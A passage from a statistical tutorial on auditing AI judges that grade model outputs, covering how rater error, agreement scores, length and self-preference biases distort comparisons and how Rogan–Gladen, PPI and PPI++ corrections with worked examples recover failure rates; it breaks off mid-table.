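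Even if the audit finds no misses in 500 passed responses, the researcher can say with 95% confidence only that there are at most about 57 among all the passed responses. The judge's sensitivity could then be as low as 44%.

Pooling the 744 labels without weights, as if they were a random sample, gives a failure rate of 6%, twelve times the true rate. It also makes the judge appear to have a sensitivity of almost 100% and a specificity of about 72%, instead of 90% and 98%.

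Researchers can also divide the passed responses into groups, for instance by how confident the judge was, and read more responses from the groups where misses are likely. But every large group still needs a fair number of labels. In one of Choi and colleagues' experiments, an audit of 200 answers grouped by the model's stated confidence had a typical error of 4.6 points when each group got the same number of labels, and 2.5 points when larger groups got proportionally more. In the largest group of passed postings in Farahat's audit, one reading could stand for 300 postings, so one careless reading could add an error of 300 postings to the estimate.

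The database-query audit in *Certified Against Which Oracle?* used this kind of design. The experts read all 73 questions whose reference answers were suspected to be faulty and found that 40 of the answers were (55%). They also read 40 questions that an earlier check had examined but not flagged, and 8 of those had faulty answers (20%). A third group contained questions nobody had examined before. The estimated share of faulty answers in the whole set ran from 12% to 23%, and the third group contributed three quarters of the variance behind that interval.

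### Precision in a working system

MagicSchool sells AI tools to schools and uses language models as judges to look for failures in its products, from harmful advice to cut-off responses. Analysts read the flags to decide what needs fixing, and false alarms had overwhelmed them. The company had a second model re-examine 140,000 flagged failures from six months of evaluations, and the second model failed to confirm 94% of them. When a supplier upgraded one of the judge models, the pass rate for factual accuracy fell from 97% to 11% in a day, though the products hadn't changed.

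In *When Evaluators Cry Wolf*, Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues (2026) reduced false flags by choosing a judge model for each of 21 types of failure and rewriting many of the rubrics to catch only clear and serious failures. They also often ran a judge several times and raised a flag only if every run failed the response. On 2,482 synthetic test cases, total flags fell from 4,002 to 88 while correct flags rose from 24 to 43, which raised precision from 0.6% to 49%.

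For reviewers with limited time to read flags, this is a large improvement, and the drop in false alarms from 3,978 to 45 is too big to be explained by how the flags were checked. The exact precision figures are less certain, because the team checked the original flags partly with fixed rules and the later ones entirely by hand. It also measured the new settings on the same cases it had used to choose them. One table note lists 20 flags for incomplete answers as real failures, but the main text counts them as false alarms. If the note is right, the final precision is about 72%.

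The study also can't give a failure rate, because nobody audited the cases that the judges passed. The team built 570 blatant failures, and the new settings caught all of them, but the paper says this doesn't measure how many ordinary failures the judges miss. The rise from 24 correct flags to 43 suggests that the old settings missed some failures, unless the rules used in the first check wrongly dismissed them.

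### When the raters are wrong

Human labels also contain errors, which distort how good the judge appears. Suppose the raters mislabel 5% of model A's 2,000 failures and 5% of its 8,000 sound responses, and everyone treats their labels as the truth.

| Judge compared with | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| The truth | 90% | 95% |
| Raters whose errors are unrelated to the judge's | 75% | 94% |
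| Raters who wrongly flag the same sound responses as the judge | 92% | 99% |

In the second row, the judge looks much worse than it is. The raters wrongly mark 400 sound responses as failures, the judge correctly passes 380 of them, and the audit counts all 380 as misses. In the third row, the judge looks better than it is because it and the raters wrongly fail the same 400 responses, perhaps because a true claim sounds implausible. The raters' labels give a failure rate of 23% in both cases, so a correction based on them would move the estimate toward 23% rather than the true 20%.

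Correcting this requires an estimate of the raters' error rates, which could come from experts who relabel a random part of the audit with more time and better sources. If the raters' sensitivity and specificity are both 0.95, an observed rate of 0.23 corresponds to a true rate of (0.23 − 0.05) / (0.95 + 0.95 − 1), or 0.20.

Recovering the judge's error rates takes a further assumption, *conditional independence*. Among responses that are truly failures, and separately among those that are truly sound, the raters' mistakes must have nothing to do with the judge's. Let h be the number of failures that the judge flags and f the number of sound responses it flags. The judge flags 2,200 responses in all, and in the second row of the table the judge and the raters both flag 1,730:

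h + f = 2,200

0.95h + 0.05f = 1,730

The solution, h = 1,800 and f = 400, matches the true figures. In the third row, they both flag 2,110 responses, and the same equations give h = 2,222, which is more failures than the model produced. An impossible answer like this is a warning, but when human and machine mistakes overlap less, the answers look reasonable. Difficult responses tend to fool both humans and machines, so it is often doubtful that their mistakes are independent.

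Existing records can be wrong in the same way. Farahat read the postings that the model had labelled as remote but the employers had not, and found that 86% of them did describe remote jobs.

### When competent raters differ

Two careful people can read the same response and rubric and reasonably give different answers, and forcing each of them to choose yes or no hides this. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, instead ask raters to mark every answer they consider reasonable. In their comparison of nine language models on 11 rating tasks, judges chosen for their agreement with forced-choice ratings performed up to 31% worse than those chosen using the fuller ratings. People and models can resolve the same ambiguity differently, and the usual comparison counts that as an error by the judge.

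An earlier version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* proves that yes-or-no answers alone can't reveal how many raters thought both answers were reasonable. Adding a "maybe" option, with an instruction to use it whenever both answers are defensible, solves the problem. In the paper's simulations, one rating per item with this option was as useful for choosing a judge as three without it. A single rating led to a different verdict from the whole population of raters on 30% of items. The simulated raters' opinions varied widely, so this figure should be much lower for a clear-cut rubric.

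The rubric should say how to count borderline items before labeling starts, because collecting more labels doesn't settle that question. A researcher who picks the rule after seeing the numbers can choose the result. If half of the judge's 800 false alarms for model B were really borderline, B's failure rate would be 20% counting only clear failures and 24% counting borderline ones too. The rule also mattered in the database-query audit. With every question included, the share of faulty answers was 35 percentage points higher among flagged questions than among those examined but not flagged. Leaving out borderline questions raised the gap to 44 points under one rule, and to 60 points under a rule that dropped any question either expert had marked as borderline.

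## Reading the audit: agreement scores and tests for uneven error

A finished audit is a list of responses, each with a gold label and a judge label. Most researchers reduce it to a single agreement score, which doesn't show where the mismatches occur or in which direction the judge errs.

### What the scores measure

Suppose people labelled all 20,000 responses in the running example. *Accuracy*, the share of the judge's labels that match theirs, is 92%. *F1* combines precision and sensitivity and leaves out the sound responses that the judge correctly passed. With 3,600 correct flags, 400 misses and 1,200 false alarms, it is 2 × 3,600 / (2 × 3,600 + 400 + 1,200), or 0.82.

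*Cohen's kappa* compares the observed agreement, here 92%, with the agreement expected by chance. The judge flags 24% of responses and the raters flag 20%, so if both flagged at random at those rates, they would agree on 65.6% of responses. Kappa is the improvement over chance divided by the largest possible improvement, (0.92 − 0.656) / (1 − 0.656), or 0.77. *Correlation* measures how closely the two sets of labels vary together, and here it is also 0.77.

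None of the four changes if the false alarms move from one model to the other:

| False alarms in A and B | Accuracy | F1 | Kappa | Correlation | Judged gap, B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 and 600 | 92% | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0 points |
| 400 and 800 | 92% | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 4 points |
| 0 and 1,200 | 92% | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 12 points |

Computing the scores for each model separately helps a little. In the running example, the judge's accuracy is 94% on A and 90% on B, so it errs more often on B. But accuracy doesn't show which way those errors shift the comparison. If the judge had missed 600 of B's failures and raised 400 false alarms, its accuracy on B would still be 90%, but B would look four points better than A instead of four points worse.

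Accuracy does limit how far wrong labels can shift the gap. With 1,600 wrong labels out of 20,000, the gap can be off by at most 16 points, which would happen if every mistake were in one model's responses and in the same direction. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) warns that a judge with 95% accuracy can cause "arbitrary bias". The bias can go in either direction, but if the two groups are equally large, mislabeling 5% of the responses can shift the gap between them by at most 10 points. Few studies of AI models report differences so large that a 10-point error wouldn't matter.

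Kappa and F1 also depend on how common failures are. If a judge keeps the sensitivity and specificity it had for A but grades the model that fails only 1% of the time, its accuracy rises slightly, to 95%, while its kappa falls from 0.82 to 0.25 and its F1 from 0.86 to 0.26. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), three experts agreed with each other on about 93% of labels but had a kappa of 0.067, which the paper treats as a side effect of nearly every label being "correct". *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) found a similar pattern among three language models but interpreted it as evidence that the models didn't agree on which answers belonged in the rare category. Kappa can't show which interpretation is right, but counting how many of the rare labels two annotators share would.

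For ratings on a scale, researchers often use a weighted kappa, which penalises each disagreement by the square of its size. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) argues that measures of this kind suit subjective tasks better than F1 does. They can still be high when a judge's error is uneven. Suppose a judge copies the human score for every response from A and adds half a point to every response from B, on a five-point scale where scores have a standard deviation of 1.14. The correlation is about 0.98 and the weighted kappa about 0.95, even though the error shifts the difference between A and B by half a point.

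A judge with a single agreement score can estimate the rate of one class accurately and another inaccurately. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) used a judge to sort the fields of machine-written bibliography entries into three classes, and a person checked 521 of those fields. Their agreement score (kappa) was 0.67. The judge put 98 fields in one class and the person put 97 there, so the judge's rate for that class was almost exactly right, even though they agreed on only 69 of the fields. The judge put 158 fields in another class and the person put 112 there, so the judge overstated that rate by about nine percentage points.

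### Scores reported, estimates left alone

Researchers reported scores of this kind in 85% of the 48 classifier studies that TeBlunthuis and colleagues reviewed, but corrected an estimate in only one. The other studies also contained many estimates that could have been corrected. Researchers reported simple statistics such as proportions in 90% of the studies, and many used the machine's labels in larger models as a predictor (44%) or as the outcome (40%).

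*Causal Bias Detection in Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used Llama 3.3 70B to extract facts from stories written by ten models. To estimate the extractor's accuracy to within five percentage points, the researchers set the audit size with a formula and drew 140 items at random, about 14 per model. The extracted facts matched the human reading in 96.4% of the cases where the text gave a clear answer, which the researchers judged sufficient to treat the extractor as faithful. The five-point margin applies only to accuracy pooled over all ten models. With 14 items from one model, even a perfect score is compatible with an error rate of 19% on that model's stories.

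### Why false findings can peak at high agreement

Arawjo simulated judges with known biases, compared two or more groups that were truly equal, and recorded how often standard tests on the raw judge scores falsely reported a difference. On five-point scales, this false finding rate was highest when agreement was about 0.8 to 0.9, a range that researchers usually call almost perfect. The rate returned to 5% only when agreement was above 0.99. For yes-or-no labels, a higher kappa reduced the risk, but the rate was still about 37% at a kappa of 0.81.

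This is because a judge's errors combine a constant bias in favour of one group with random noise. Less noise raises the agreement score, but it also shrinks the standard error of the comparison, so the same bias is more likely to be mistaken for a real effect. Suppose a judge adds 0.3 standard deviations to one group's scores, about a third of a point on Arawjo's five-point scale, and each group has 200 responses. If noise lowers the correlation between the judge's scores and human scores to 0.45 within each group, a test reports a false difference 27% of the time. That rate rises to 56% at a correlation of 0.71 and 77% at 0.89.

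The risk keeps rising with agreement on a continuous scale, but on a five-point scale it eventually falls because the judge has to round. If a nearly noiseless judge favours one group by a third of a point, its scores will usually round back to the human score, and the bias disappears from the data. The level of agreement at which the risk peaks therefore depends on the scale. Arawjo found the peak at 0.92 to 0.95 on seven-point scales, where half a point is a smaller part of the spread. Yes-or-no labels behave differently because the judge can favour one group only by getting labels wrong, which lowers kappa.

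These results depend on the biases Arawjo put into the simulations. The excess false findings come from uneven error, which he set at 0.03, 0.07 or 0.30 standard deviations. Simulated judges with noise but no bias kept to the 5% rate at every level of agreement. The simulations therefore don't show that judges with high agreement are more often biased. The false finding rate also isn't always 37% at a kappa of 0.81, because it rises with the sample size, as it did in the running example.

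### The 860 essays

Arawjo's study of student essays shows the same thing with real judges. The essays came from American students learning English and covered four topics: being busy, distance learning, the impact of technology, and positive attitudes. Each of the six judges came from a different provider, and Arawjo averaged their scores, as a researcher might do to even out any one judge's quirks.

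On a separate validation set, the panel's scores correlated at 0.76 with human scores. In the audit of 120 essays, weighted kappa was 0.66, which is conventionally considered substantial agreement. However, the panel's raw scores still differed significantly between topics (p = 0.00019). Three of the six pairs of topics differed significantly, and the panel scored essays on distance learning 0.17 points below those on positive attitudes.

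The trained raters' average scores for the four topics ranged from 3.06 to 3.15 and did not differ significantly (p = 0.47). The panel scored the essays on being busy 0.15 points too high on average and those on distance learning 0.06 points too low. After correction with prediction-powered inference, the p-value was 0.31 and no pair of topics differed significantly.

To check that this wasn't a lucky audit, he redrew the 120 audited essays 300 times. The median kappa was 0.63, so most of these audits would have reassured the researcher. The raw test doesn't use the audit, so its false finding was the same in every draw. The corrected test reported a difference in 15 of the 300 draws, or 5%.

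Arawjo chose these four topics because the human scores were so similar, and most of the six judges are small, cheap models, so the case doesn't show how often this happens. But it can happen even with random sampling, blinded raters, a panel of judges and a respectable kappa.

### Length, position and family

Recent studies have measured some well-known causes of uneven error. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) had people compare 2,205 pairs of responses in seven languages and gave the same pairs to twelve AI judges.

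**Length.** The judges preferred the longer response in 64.9% of comparisons and people in 60.2%. For overall quality, judges and people chose the longer response equally often when the two were similar in length, but judges chose it 9.1 percentage points more often when it was at least twice as long. Longer responses also contain more, so the judges may partly be favouring content rather than length. The gap between judges and people was 7.5 to 8.9 points in English, Norwegian, Spanish and Urdu but about zero in Hindi and Yoruba, so a study that compares languages could mistake the judges' stronger preference for length for a difference between the languages.

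In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), judges and people rated how verbose responses were. The judges' ratings correlated with response length at 0.87 and the people's at 0.44, so people evidently based their ratings on more than length.

*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) studies a related preference for the more informative answer, even when it is wrong. Judges of image descriptions and similar responses scored above 65% on a benchmark where the more informative answer was misleading in 32% of cases. When the researchers raised that share to 50%, accuracy fell to little better than guessing. A judge's agreement score can therefore depend on how often the audit includes the kind of case the judge tends to get wrong.

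Arawjo gives a constructed example of length bias hiding an effect. An instruction to write plainly improves feedback by 1.5 points out of 25 but also shortens it, and the judge gives longer feedback higher scores. The judge therefore scores the plain version 0.08 points lower, even though agreement is 0.83 in an audit of 15 responses per version.

A judge comparing two responses may favour whichever comes first, which is called position bias. Mikhailov and colleagues had judges make each comparison in both orders. On average, the judges picked the first slot both times in 15% of cases and the second slot both times in 4%. The effect was largest for small judge models, such as Qwen2.5-7B, and close to zero for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Using both orders stops the bias from favouring one of the models being compared, but the judges changed their verdicts about a third of the time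 when the order changed.

**Self-preference.** A judge may also favour its own responses or those of related models. Mikhailov and colleagues tested twelve pairings of a judge with itself or a related model, and found a preference of 5 to 11 points in nine of them, relative to human annotators and other judges. The largest was GPT-5's preference for responses from GPT-4. GPT-4o-mini favoured its own responses by 10 points but marked down GPT-4's by 7, and Llama 3.3 70B slightly disfavoured its own. The preference was strongest for overall quality and naturalness (over 5 points each) and weakest for safety (1.7 points). The newest of these judges date from 2025, so current models may behave differently.

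Self-preference is hard to measure because a strong model may deserve the high marks it gives itself. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reviews earlier work showing that simple score gaps mix bias with real quality. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) addresses this problem on medical questions by comparing the rank a model gives its own answer with the average rank other models give that same answer. This method needs no human labels, but it treats the other models as neutral.

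*Judging the Judges* (2026) instead uses pairs that ought to tie, so that any consistent preference is bias. The score is the share of verdicts for one kind of response minus the share for the other, and it runs from −1 to 1. The pairs need to be built carefully. In the set that tests for a preference for formatted text, the formatted response always came first, so a judge that favours whichever response comes first would appear to favour formatting unless the researcher swaps the order.

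A panel of judges doesn't remove biases that its members share. In Mikhailov and colleagues' study, the five best judges had a kappa of 0.46 with each other but only 0.28 with people. In 8.9% of comparisons, all five gave the same verdict and the human annotator gave a different one. The five judges' majority vote did slightly worse than the best single judge.

### Testing for uneven error

Suppose the audit in the running example covers 400 random responses from each model and happens to match the true error rates exactly. The researcher starts with the judge's error rates for each model and their 95% intervals:

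| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms among sound responses | 16 of 320: 5% (3.1% to 8.0%) | 32 of 320: 10% (7.2% to 13.8%) |
| Misses among failures | 8 of 80: 10% (5.2% to 18.5%) | 8 of 80: 10% (5.2% to 18.5%) |
| Average error, judge minus gold | +2 points (−0.4 to 4.4) | +6 points (3.0 to 9.0) |

The interval for the difference between the two false-alarm rates runs from 0.9 to 9.1 points. Because it excludes zero, it is evidence that the rates differ, even though their separate intervals overlap slightly. The same table is worth making for short and long responses, for each language and for each topic, since the models may differ in any of these.

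The next step is to regress the judge's error (+1 for a false alarm, −1 for a miss, 0 otherwise) on the predictors in the main analysis. If the main analysis uses the judge's label as its outcome, the coefficients estimate the biases that Ludwig and colleagues described. With the model as the only predictor, the coefficient is 4 points, with an interval from 0.1 to 7.9. This estimate is more useful than any agreement score because it is in the same units as the finding. It also captures bias from causes nobody thought of. If the audit oversampled some responses, the regression needs the sampling weights.

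The judge's average error can differ between two models even if its error rates on passes and failures are the same for both, because the average also depends on how often each model fails. With the error rates it has for A, the judge overstates a 20% failure rate by 2 points and understates a 50% failure rate by 2.5. To find out whether the error rates themselves differ, the researcher can test whether the judge's label still depends on the model once the gold label is known. TeBlunthuis and colleagues suggest a likelihood-ratio test for this. The researcher fits one regression that predicts the judge's label from the gold label alone and another that adds the study's variables, then tests whether the second fits better than chance would explain.

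In the 400-response audit, this test gives a p-value of 0.015 when applied only to false alarms and 0.053 when applied to false alarms and misses together. The second p-value is higher because including misses, where there is no difference to detect, reduces the test's power. It is best to choose the version before looking at the results.

If the judge's label is a predictor in the regression, the danger is that the judge's errors depend on the outcome. For example, the researcher would check whether, among responses with the same gold label, the judge flags a response more often when the user was dissatisfied. TeBlunthuis and colleagues describe a test, suggested by Christian Fong and Matthew Tyler, of whether the machine's labels are related to the part of the outcome that the regression leaves unexplained.

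For logistic regression, *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) enters each text twice, once with the gold label and once with the judge's, and tests whether the effect differs between the two copies. Its standard errors account for both copies coming from the same text. Where the judge's labels had led to a wrong conclusion, the two effects usually differed, so most of those mistakes weren't just small changes that moved a p-value across 0.05.

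All these tests count every mismatch with the gold label as the judge's error. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) dispute that in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*. The three researchers independently relabelled 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies and gave the same instructions to 13 models. All but one older model agreed with the researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with each other. Models and people tended to disagree on the same texts, and clearer instructions reduced the disagreement.

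That is a good reason to reread the mismatches and to check whether human raters also disagree more about one model's responses. It is a weaker reason to treat human and machine labels as interchangeable, because agreement rates don't show the direction of the disagreements. For example, two annotators can each match a third on 90% of texts even if one mostly answers "yes" on the rest and the other mostly answers "no".

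### Why a clean result is weak evidence

Small audits rarely detect uneven errors that are large enough to matter. For the false gap of 4 points in the running example, the error regression performs roughly as follows:

| Gold labels per model | Margin of error for the bias | Chance of detecting it |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | ±14 points | under 10% |
| 100 | ±8 points | 17% |
| 400 | ±4 points | 53% |
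| 800 | ±3 points | 82% |

The main comparison, with 10,000 responses per model, has a margin of 1.2 points, so it will show a false gap that the audit is unlikely to detect. With 30 labels per model, the researcher should expect a result of "no significant unevenness" whether or not the judge is fair. Fiedler (2026) therefore says in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that an interval for the difference in Youden's J that includes zero is necessary but not sufficient for assuming that the judge treats two models alike.

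A significant result can also be a false positive. A researcher who runs 20 independent tests at the 5% level, across lengths, languages, topics and kinds of error, has a 64% chance of at least one significant result even if the judge's error rates don't differ. Tests on the variables in the main analysis should therefore come first, and results for other variables are best treated as hints about which responses to reread.

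The interval for the bias is more informative than whether the test is significant. If the interval ran from −0.5 to 0.5 points, uneven grading could not explain a reported gap of 4 points. If it ran from −10 to 18, the test would also find nothing significant, but the audit would leave the true gap highly uncertain. Arawjo advises correcting the estimate whatever the agreement score. TeBlunthuis and colleagues use tests for uneven error to choose the correction, since some methods fail when the errors depend on the study's variables.

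## Correcting a rate or an average

An audit gives a researcher enough information to correct the failure rate calculated from the judge's grades and to compute a valid confidence interval for the corrected rate. Two families of methods do this, usually with similar results, but they rest on different assumptions, and researchers disagree about which to use.

Take model B, whose true failure rate is 20% although the judge puts it at 26%. Suppose people label a random 300 of its 10,000 responses:

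| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 51 | 6 | 57 |
| Sound | 24 | 219 | 243 |
| Total | 75 | 225 | 300 |

The raters find failures in 19% of the 300 responses, and the judge flags 25% of them. It wrongly flags 24 responses (8%) and misses 6 failures (2%).

The simplest estimate uses only the human labels, which gives 19%. Its standard error is √(0.19 × 0.81 / 300), or 0.023, so the 95% interval runs from 14.6% to 23.4%. That interval is valid, so a correction is worth making only if it gives a narrower one.

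### Inverting the judge's error rates

The Rogan–Gladen correction takes the equation that links the judged rate p to the true rate θ through Youden's J, p = J × θ + (1 − specificity), and solves it for θ:

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / J

In the audit, the judge's sensitivity is 51/57, or 0.895, and its specificity is 219/243, or 0.901, which makes J 0.796. The judged rate for all 10,000 responses is 0.26, so:

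θ = (0.26 + 0.901 − 1) / 0.796 = 0.20

This estimate depends on three measured quantities, each with its own uncertainty. The standard way to combine them, called the delta method, multiplies the variance of each quantity by the square of how strongly the estimate responds to it, then adds the results. With N responses graded by the judge, and n₀ sound responses and n₁ failures in the audit, the variance is:

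[p(1 − p)/N + (1 − θ)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/n₀ + θ² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/n₁] / J²

For model B, the three terms in the brackets are 0.000019, 0.000233 and 0.000068. They add up to 0.000320, and dividing by J² gives 0.000505. The standard error is the square root of that, 0.0225 (2.25 percentage points), which is barely better than with the human labels alone. Almost three quarters of the variance comes from uncertainty about the specificity and only 6% from the 10,000 judged responses, so having the judge grade a million more would only reduce the standard error to 2.18 points.

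This formula is unreliable in small audits. If the judge catches all 10 failures in an audit, the formula treats its sensitivity as 100%, with no uncertainty. Lee and colleagues therefore use an adjusted interval that Zsolt Lang and Jenő Reiczigel published in 2014. It adds one correct and one incorrect label to each of the judge's two records, so the judge's sensitivity for model B becomes 52/59 and its specificity 220/245. It also pulls the judged rate very slightly towards 50%, shifts the centre of the interval a little, and cuts off anything below 0 or above 1. For model B, the adjusted interval runs from 15.8% to 24.9%.

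Dividing by J² makes the method unstable when the judge is poor. At a J of 0.2, it multiplies the variance by 25. Fiedler notes that this instability is specific to the Rogan–Gladen formula, since other corrections degrade more gradually. He also warns that when J is low, it is often wiser to distrust every estimate than to switch formulas.

### Adding back the average error

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, proposed a correction that never estimates sensitivity or specificity. It takes the judge's rate for all the responses and adds the average of (gold label − judge label) in the audit:

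θ = 0.26 + (0.19 − 0.25) = 0.20

The judge overstated the failure rate by 6 points in the audit, so the researcher subtracts 6 points from the overall rate.

This works without any model of the judge's errors because the judge's labels enter the formula twice with opposite signs. If the audit is random, the judge's rate in the audit equals its overall rate on average over many possible audits, so the two cancel and leave the average gold label. The estimate is therefore right on average even if the judge errs more on long responses, is biased against a certain style or flags responses at random. A bad judge does make the interval wider.

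The same formula corrects an average score on a five-point scale, because the argument doesn't require yes-or-no labels either. Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that the formula has long been known to survey statisticians as the *difference estimator*. The argument does require that nobody tuned the judge on the audit items.

The variance has two parts, one from the audit and one from the full set:

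variance = Var(judge − gold)/n + Var(judge)/N

In the audit, the error is +1 for 8% of responses, −1 for 2% and 0 for the rest. Its variance is 0.08 + 0.02 − 0.06², or 0.0964. Dividing by 300 gives 0.000321, the full set adds 0.26 × 0.74 / 10,000, or 0.000019, and the square root of the total is 0.018. (The formula treats the audit and the full set as separate samples. Here the 300 responses are part of the 10,000, but allowing for that only changes the standard error from 0.0185 to 0.0181.)

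### Choosing how much weight to give the judge

PPI can give a less precise estimate than the human labels alone. This happens with the model that fails 1% of the time when the judge wrongly flags 5% of its sound responses, because the judge's errors then vary far more than the human labels do. With 300 human labels, the standard error is about 1.3 points for PPI and 1.5 for Rogan–Gladen, but only 0.6 for the human labels alone.

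PPI++, which Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic introduced in *PPI++* (2023), solves this by giving the judge a weight, λ:

θ = gold rate in the audit + λ × (judge's rate overall − judge's rate in the audit)

A weight of 1 gives ordinary PPI, and a weight of 0 gives the human labels alone. Any weight fixed in advance keeps the estimate right on average, so the researcher is free to pick the one with the smallest variance:

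λ = [Cov(gold, judge) / Var(judge)] × N/(N + n)

Both labels mark a failure in 51 of the 300 audited responses, or 17%. The covariance is therefore 0.17 − 0.19 × 0.25, or 0.1225. The variance of the judge's labels is 0.25 × 0.75, or 0.1875, and N/(N + n) is 10,000/10,300. That makes λ 0.634, and the estimate is:

θ = 0.19 + 0.634 × (0.26 − 0.25) = 0.196

With the best weight, the variance is the human-only variance multiplied by (1 − r² × N/(N + n)), where r is the correlation between human and judge labels. Here r is 0.72, so the variance falls by about half and the standard error is 0.016. Without the judge, a researcher would need about 600 human labels to get the same standard error. For the model with a 1% failure rate, the weight falls to about 0.15 and the standard error is 0.54 percentage points, slightly smaller than with human labels alone.

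For yes-or-no labels, it is easy to calculate nearly the same answer by hand. In the audit, 68% of the flagged responses (51 of 75) and 2.7% of the passed ones (6 of 225) were failures. The judge flagged 26% of the full set and passed 74%, so the estimated failure rate is 0.26 × 0.68 + 0.74 × 0.027 = 0.197.

*PPI++* presents an estimator that, in large samples, is never worse than using the human labels alone. In practice, the researcher estimates the weight λ from those same labels, and with only a couple of dozen of them, a poor choice of λ can reduce precision somewhat.

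The Rogan–Gladen correction turns out to fit the same formula. If the error rates come from the audit, a little algebra shows that it is identical to using a weight of 1/J, which is 1.26 here:

| Method | Weight on the judge | Estimate | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0 | 19.0% | 2.3 points | 14.6% to 23.4% |
| PPI++ | 0.63 | 19.6% | 1.6 points | 16.5% to 22.8% |
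| PPI | 1 | 20.0% | 1.8 points | 16.4% to 23.6% |
| Rogan–Gladen | 1.26 | 20.3% | 2.2 points | 15.9% to 24.7% |

All four intervals contain the true 20% and exclude the judge's 26%. PPI's estimate is exactly 20% by luck, and over many audits PPI++ would usually be closer to the true rate.

The judge flagged 25% of the audited responses but 26% of the full set, so the audit probably drew slightly too few failures. Each method in the table therefore raises the audit's human-labelled rate of 19% slightly, by a different amount. Had the judge flagged exactly 26% in the audit, all four methods would have given 19%. With a random audit, the estimate is based on the human labels, and the judge's grades only adjust it for chance differences between the audited sample and the full set.

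### How the corrections did in tests

Lee and colleagues tested the Rogan–Gladen correction in simulations with 1,000 judged responses and 200 audited ones, of which 100 were truly correct and 100 incorrect. The judge had a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. They tried 21 true rates between 0% and 100% and ran 10,000 simulations for each. The naive 95% interval almost never contained the true rate, except at the few rates where the judge's errors nearly cancel. The adjusted interval contained it about 95% of the time at every true rate.

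They then used real votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people see responses from two anonymous models and pick the better one. They estimated the win rate of each of six models, which is the share of comparisons it won. GPT-4.1-mini judged the same pairs, and in each of 100 random splits the researchers used a tenth of the human votes as the audit. The naive win rate was biased for all six models, and the correction brought the average bias close to zero. The corrected 95% intervals contained the human win rate in 95% to 99% of splits, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

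A correction reduces bias but adds noise, and intervals that wide can make a ranking less accurate when the judge is good and the audit is small. When Gemini-3-Flash was the judge, the naive win rates never ranked the six models in the same order as the human votes, while the corrected rates did in 37 of 100 splits. When GPT-4.1 was the judge, the naive order was correct in 86 splits, and the corrected order in only 46. With an audit four times as large, the correction helped again, with 75 correct orderings against 61.

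Lee and colleagues also asked when their method beats averaging the same number of human labels, assuming the judge can grade an unlimited number of responses. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 0.85, and the true rate can't be too close to 0% or 100%. When both are 0.90, the true rate must be between 17% and 83%. Model B is just inside that range, which is why Rogan–Gladen improved so little on the human labels. None of the seven judges they tried on Arena comparisons involving the model Alpaca-13B met the condition, although stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. GPT-4.1-mini met it on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

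That result applies to Rogan–Gladen, not to AI judges in general, because PPI++ can give a weak judge a small weight.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, by Yiqun Chen and colleagues, proves that for yes-or-no labels and a random audit, PPI++ has the smallest large-sample variance possible without further assumptions. PPI comes next and Rogan–Gladen last, except that the two tie when the judge is perfect. The order depends on how far each method's weight is from the best one. For any imperfect judge that is better than chance, the best weight is below 1, PPI uses 1, and Rogan–Gladen uses 1/J, which is above 1.

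Chen and colleagues simulated data sets of 2,000 responses, about 20, 100 or 200 of which had human labels. When the judge's sensitivity and specificity were equal, PPI++ intervals were typically 35% to 55% narrower than PPI intervals. When the judge was right only 60% of the time, Rogan–Gladen intervals were roughly ten times as wide as PPI++ intervals.

They also used Arena votes from three match-ups between Claude Opus 4 and another model. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 were the judges, and each audit had 40 to 50 human labels. In three of the six combinations of judge and match-up, the naive 90% interval did not contain the human win rate in any of 1,000 random splits. PPI++ intervals contained it about 90% of the time and were 27 to 30 points wide. PPI intervals were 35 to 44 points wide. Rogan–Gladen intervals always contained the human win rate, but they were 76 to 96 points wide and so ruled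 out few possible values.

PPI++ clearly performs best in that comparison, but the textbook formula applied to the 40 to 50 human labels alone would give intervals of about 23 to 26 points. The judges had a J between 0.14 and 0.46, so their grades added little information. Arena voters may also disagree with each other a lot, which would limit any judge's accuracy.

For ratings on a scale, PPI needs only the average error from the audit, while Rogan–Gladen needs a full table of how often the judge gives each score for each true score. With six categories, that table has 36 entries, and rare categories get very few labels. Lee and colleagues simulated 1,000 paper reviews with a judge that avoided extreme scores. The judge put 312 papers in the "weak accept" category when the true number was 250, and the correction reduced the count to 265.

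When scores are on a scale, PPI++ is no longer the best possible method, because its single weight is suited to human scores that rise in a straight line with the judge's. If people score outputs the judge gave a 4 or a 5 about the same, but score those it gave a 3 much lower, it is better to replace each judge score with the average human score for the audited items that received it, and then apply PPI to the replaced scores. In Chen and colleagues' simulations, flexible versions of this idea gave the narrowest intervals when the relationship was curved, although PPI and PPI++ still had the right coverage.

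### When the audit comes from somewhere else

Lee and colleagues recommend Rogan–Gladen despite its higher variance because audits often don't come from the data under study. Human labels are expensive, so a team may audit its judge once and then use the judge on new batches for months.

Suppose the 300 audited responses date from a time when model B failed only 10% of the time. It now fails 20% of the time, and the judge's sensitivity and specificity are still both 0.90. The judge would have flagged about 18% of the old responses, and it flags 26% of the new ones:

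| Method | Calculation | Estimate (truth: 20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 10% | 10% |
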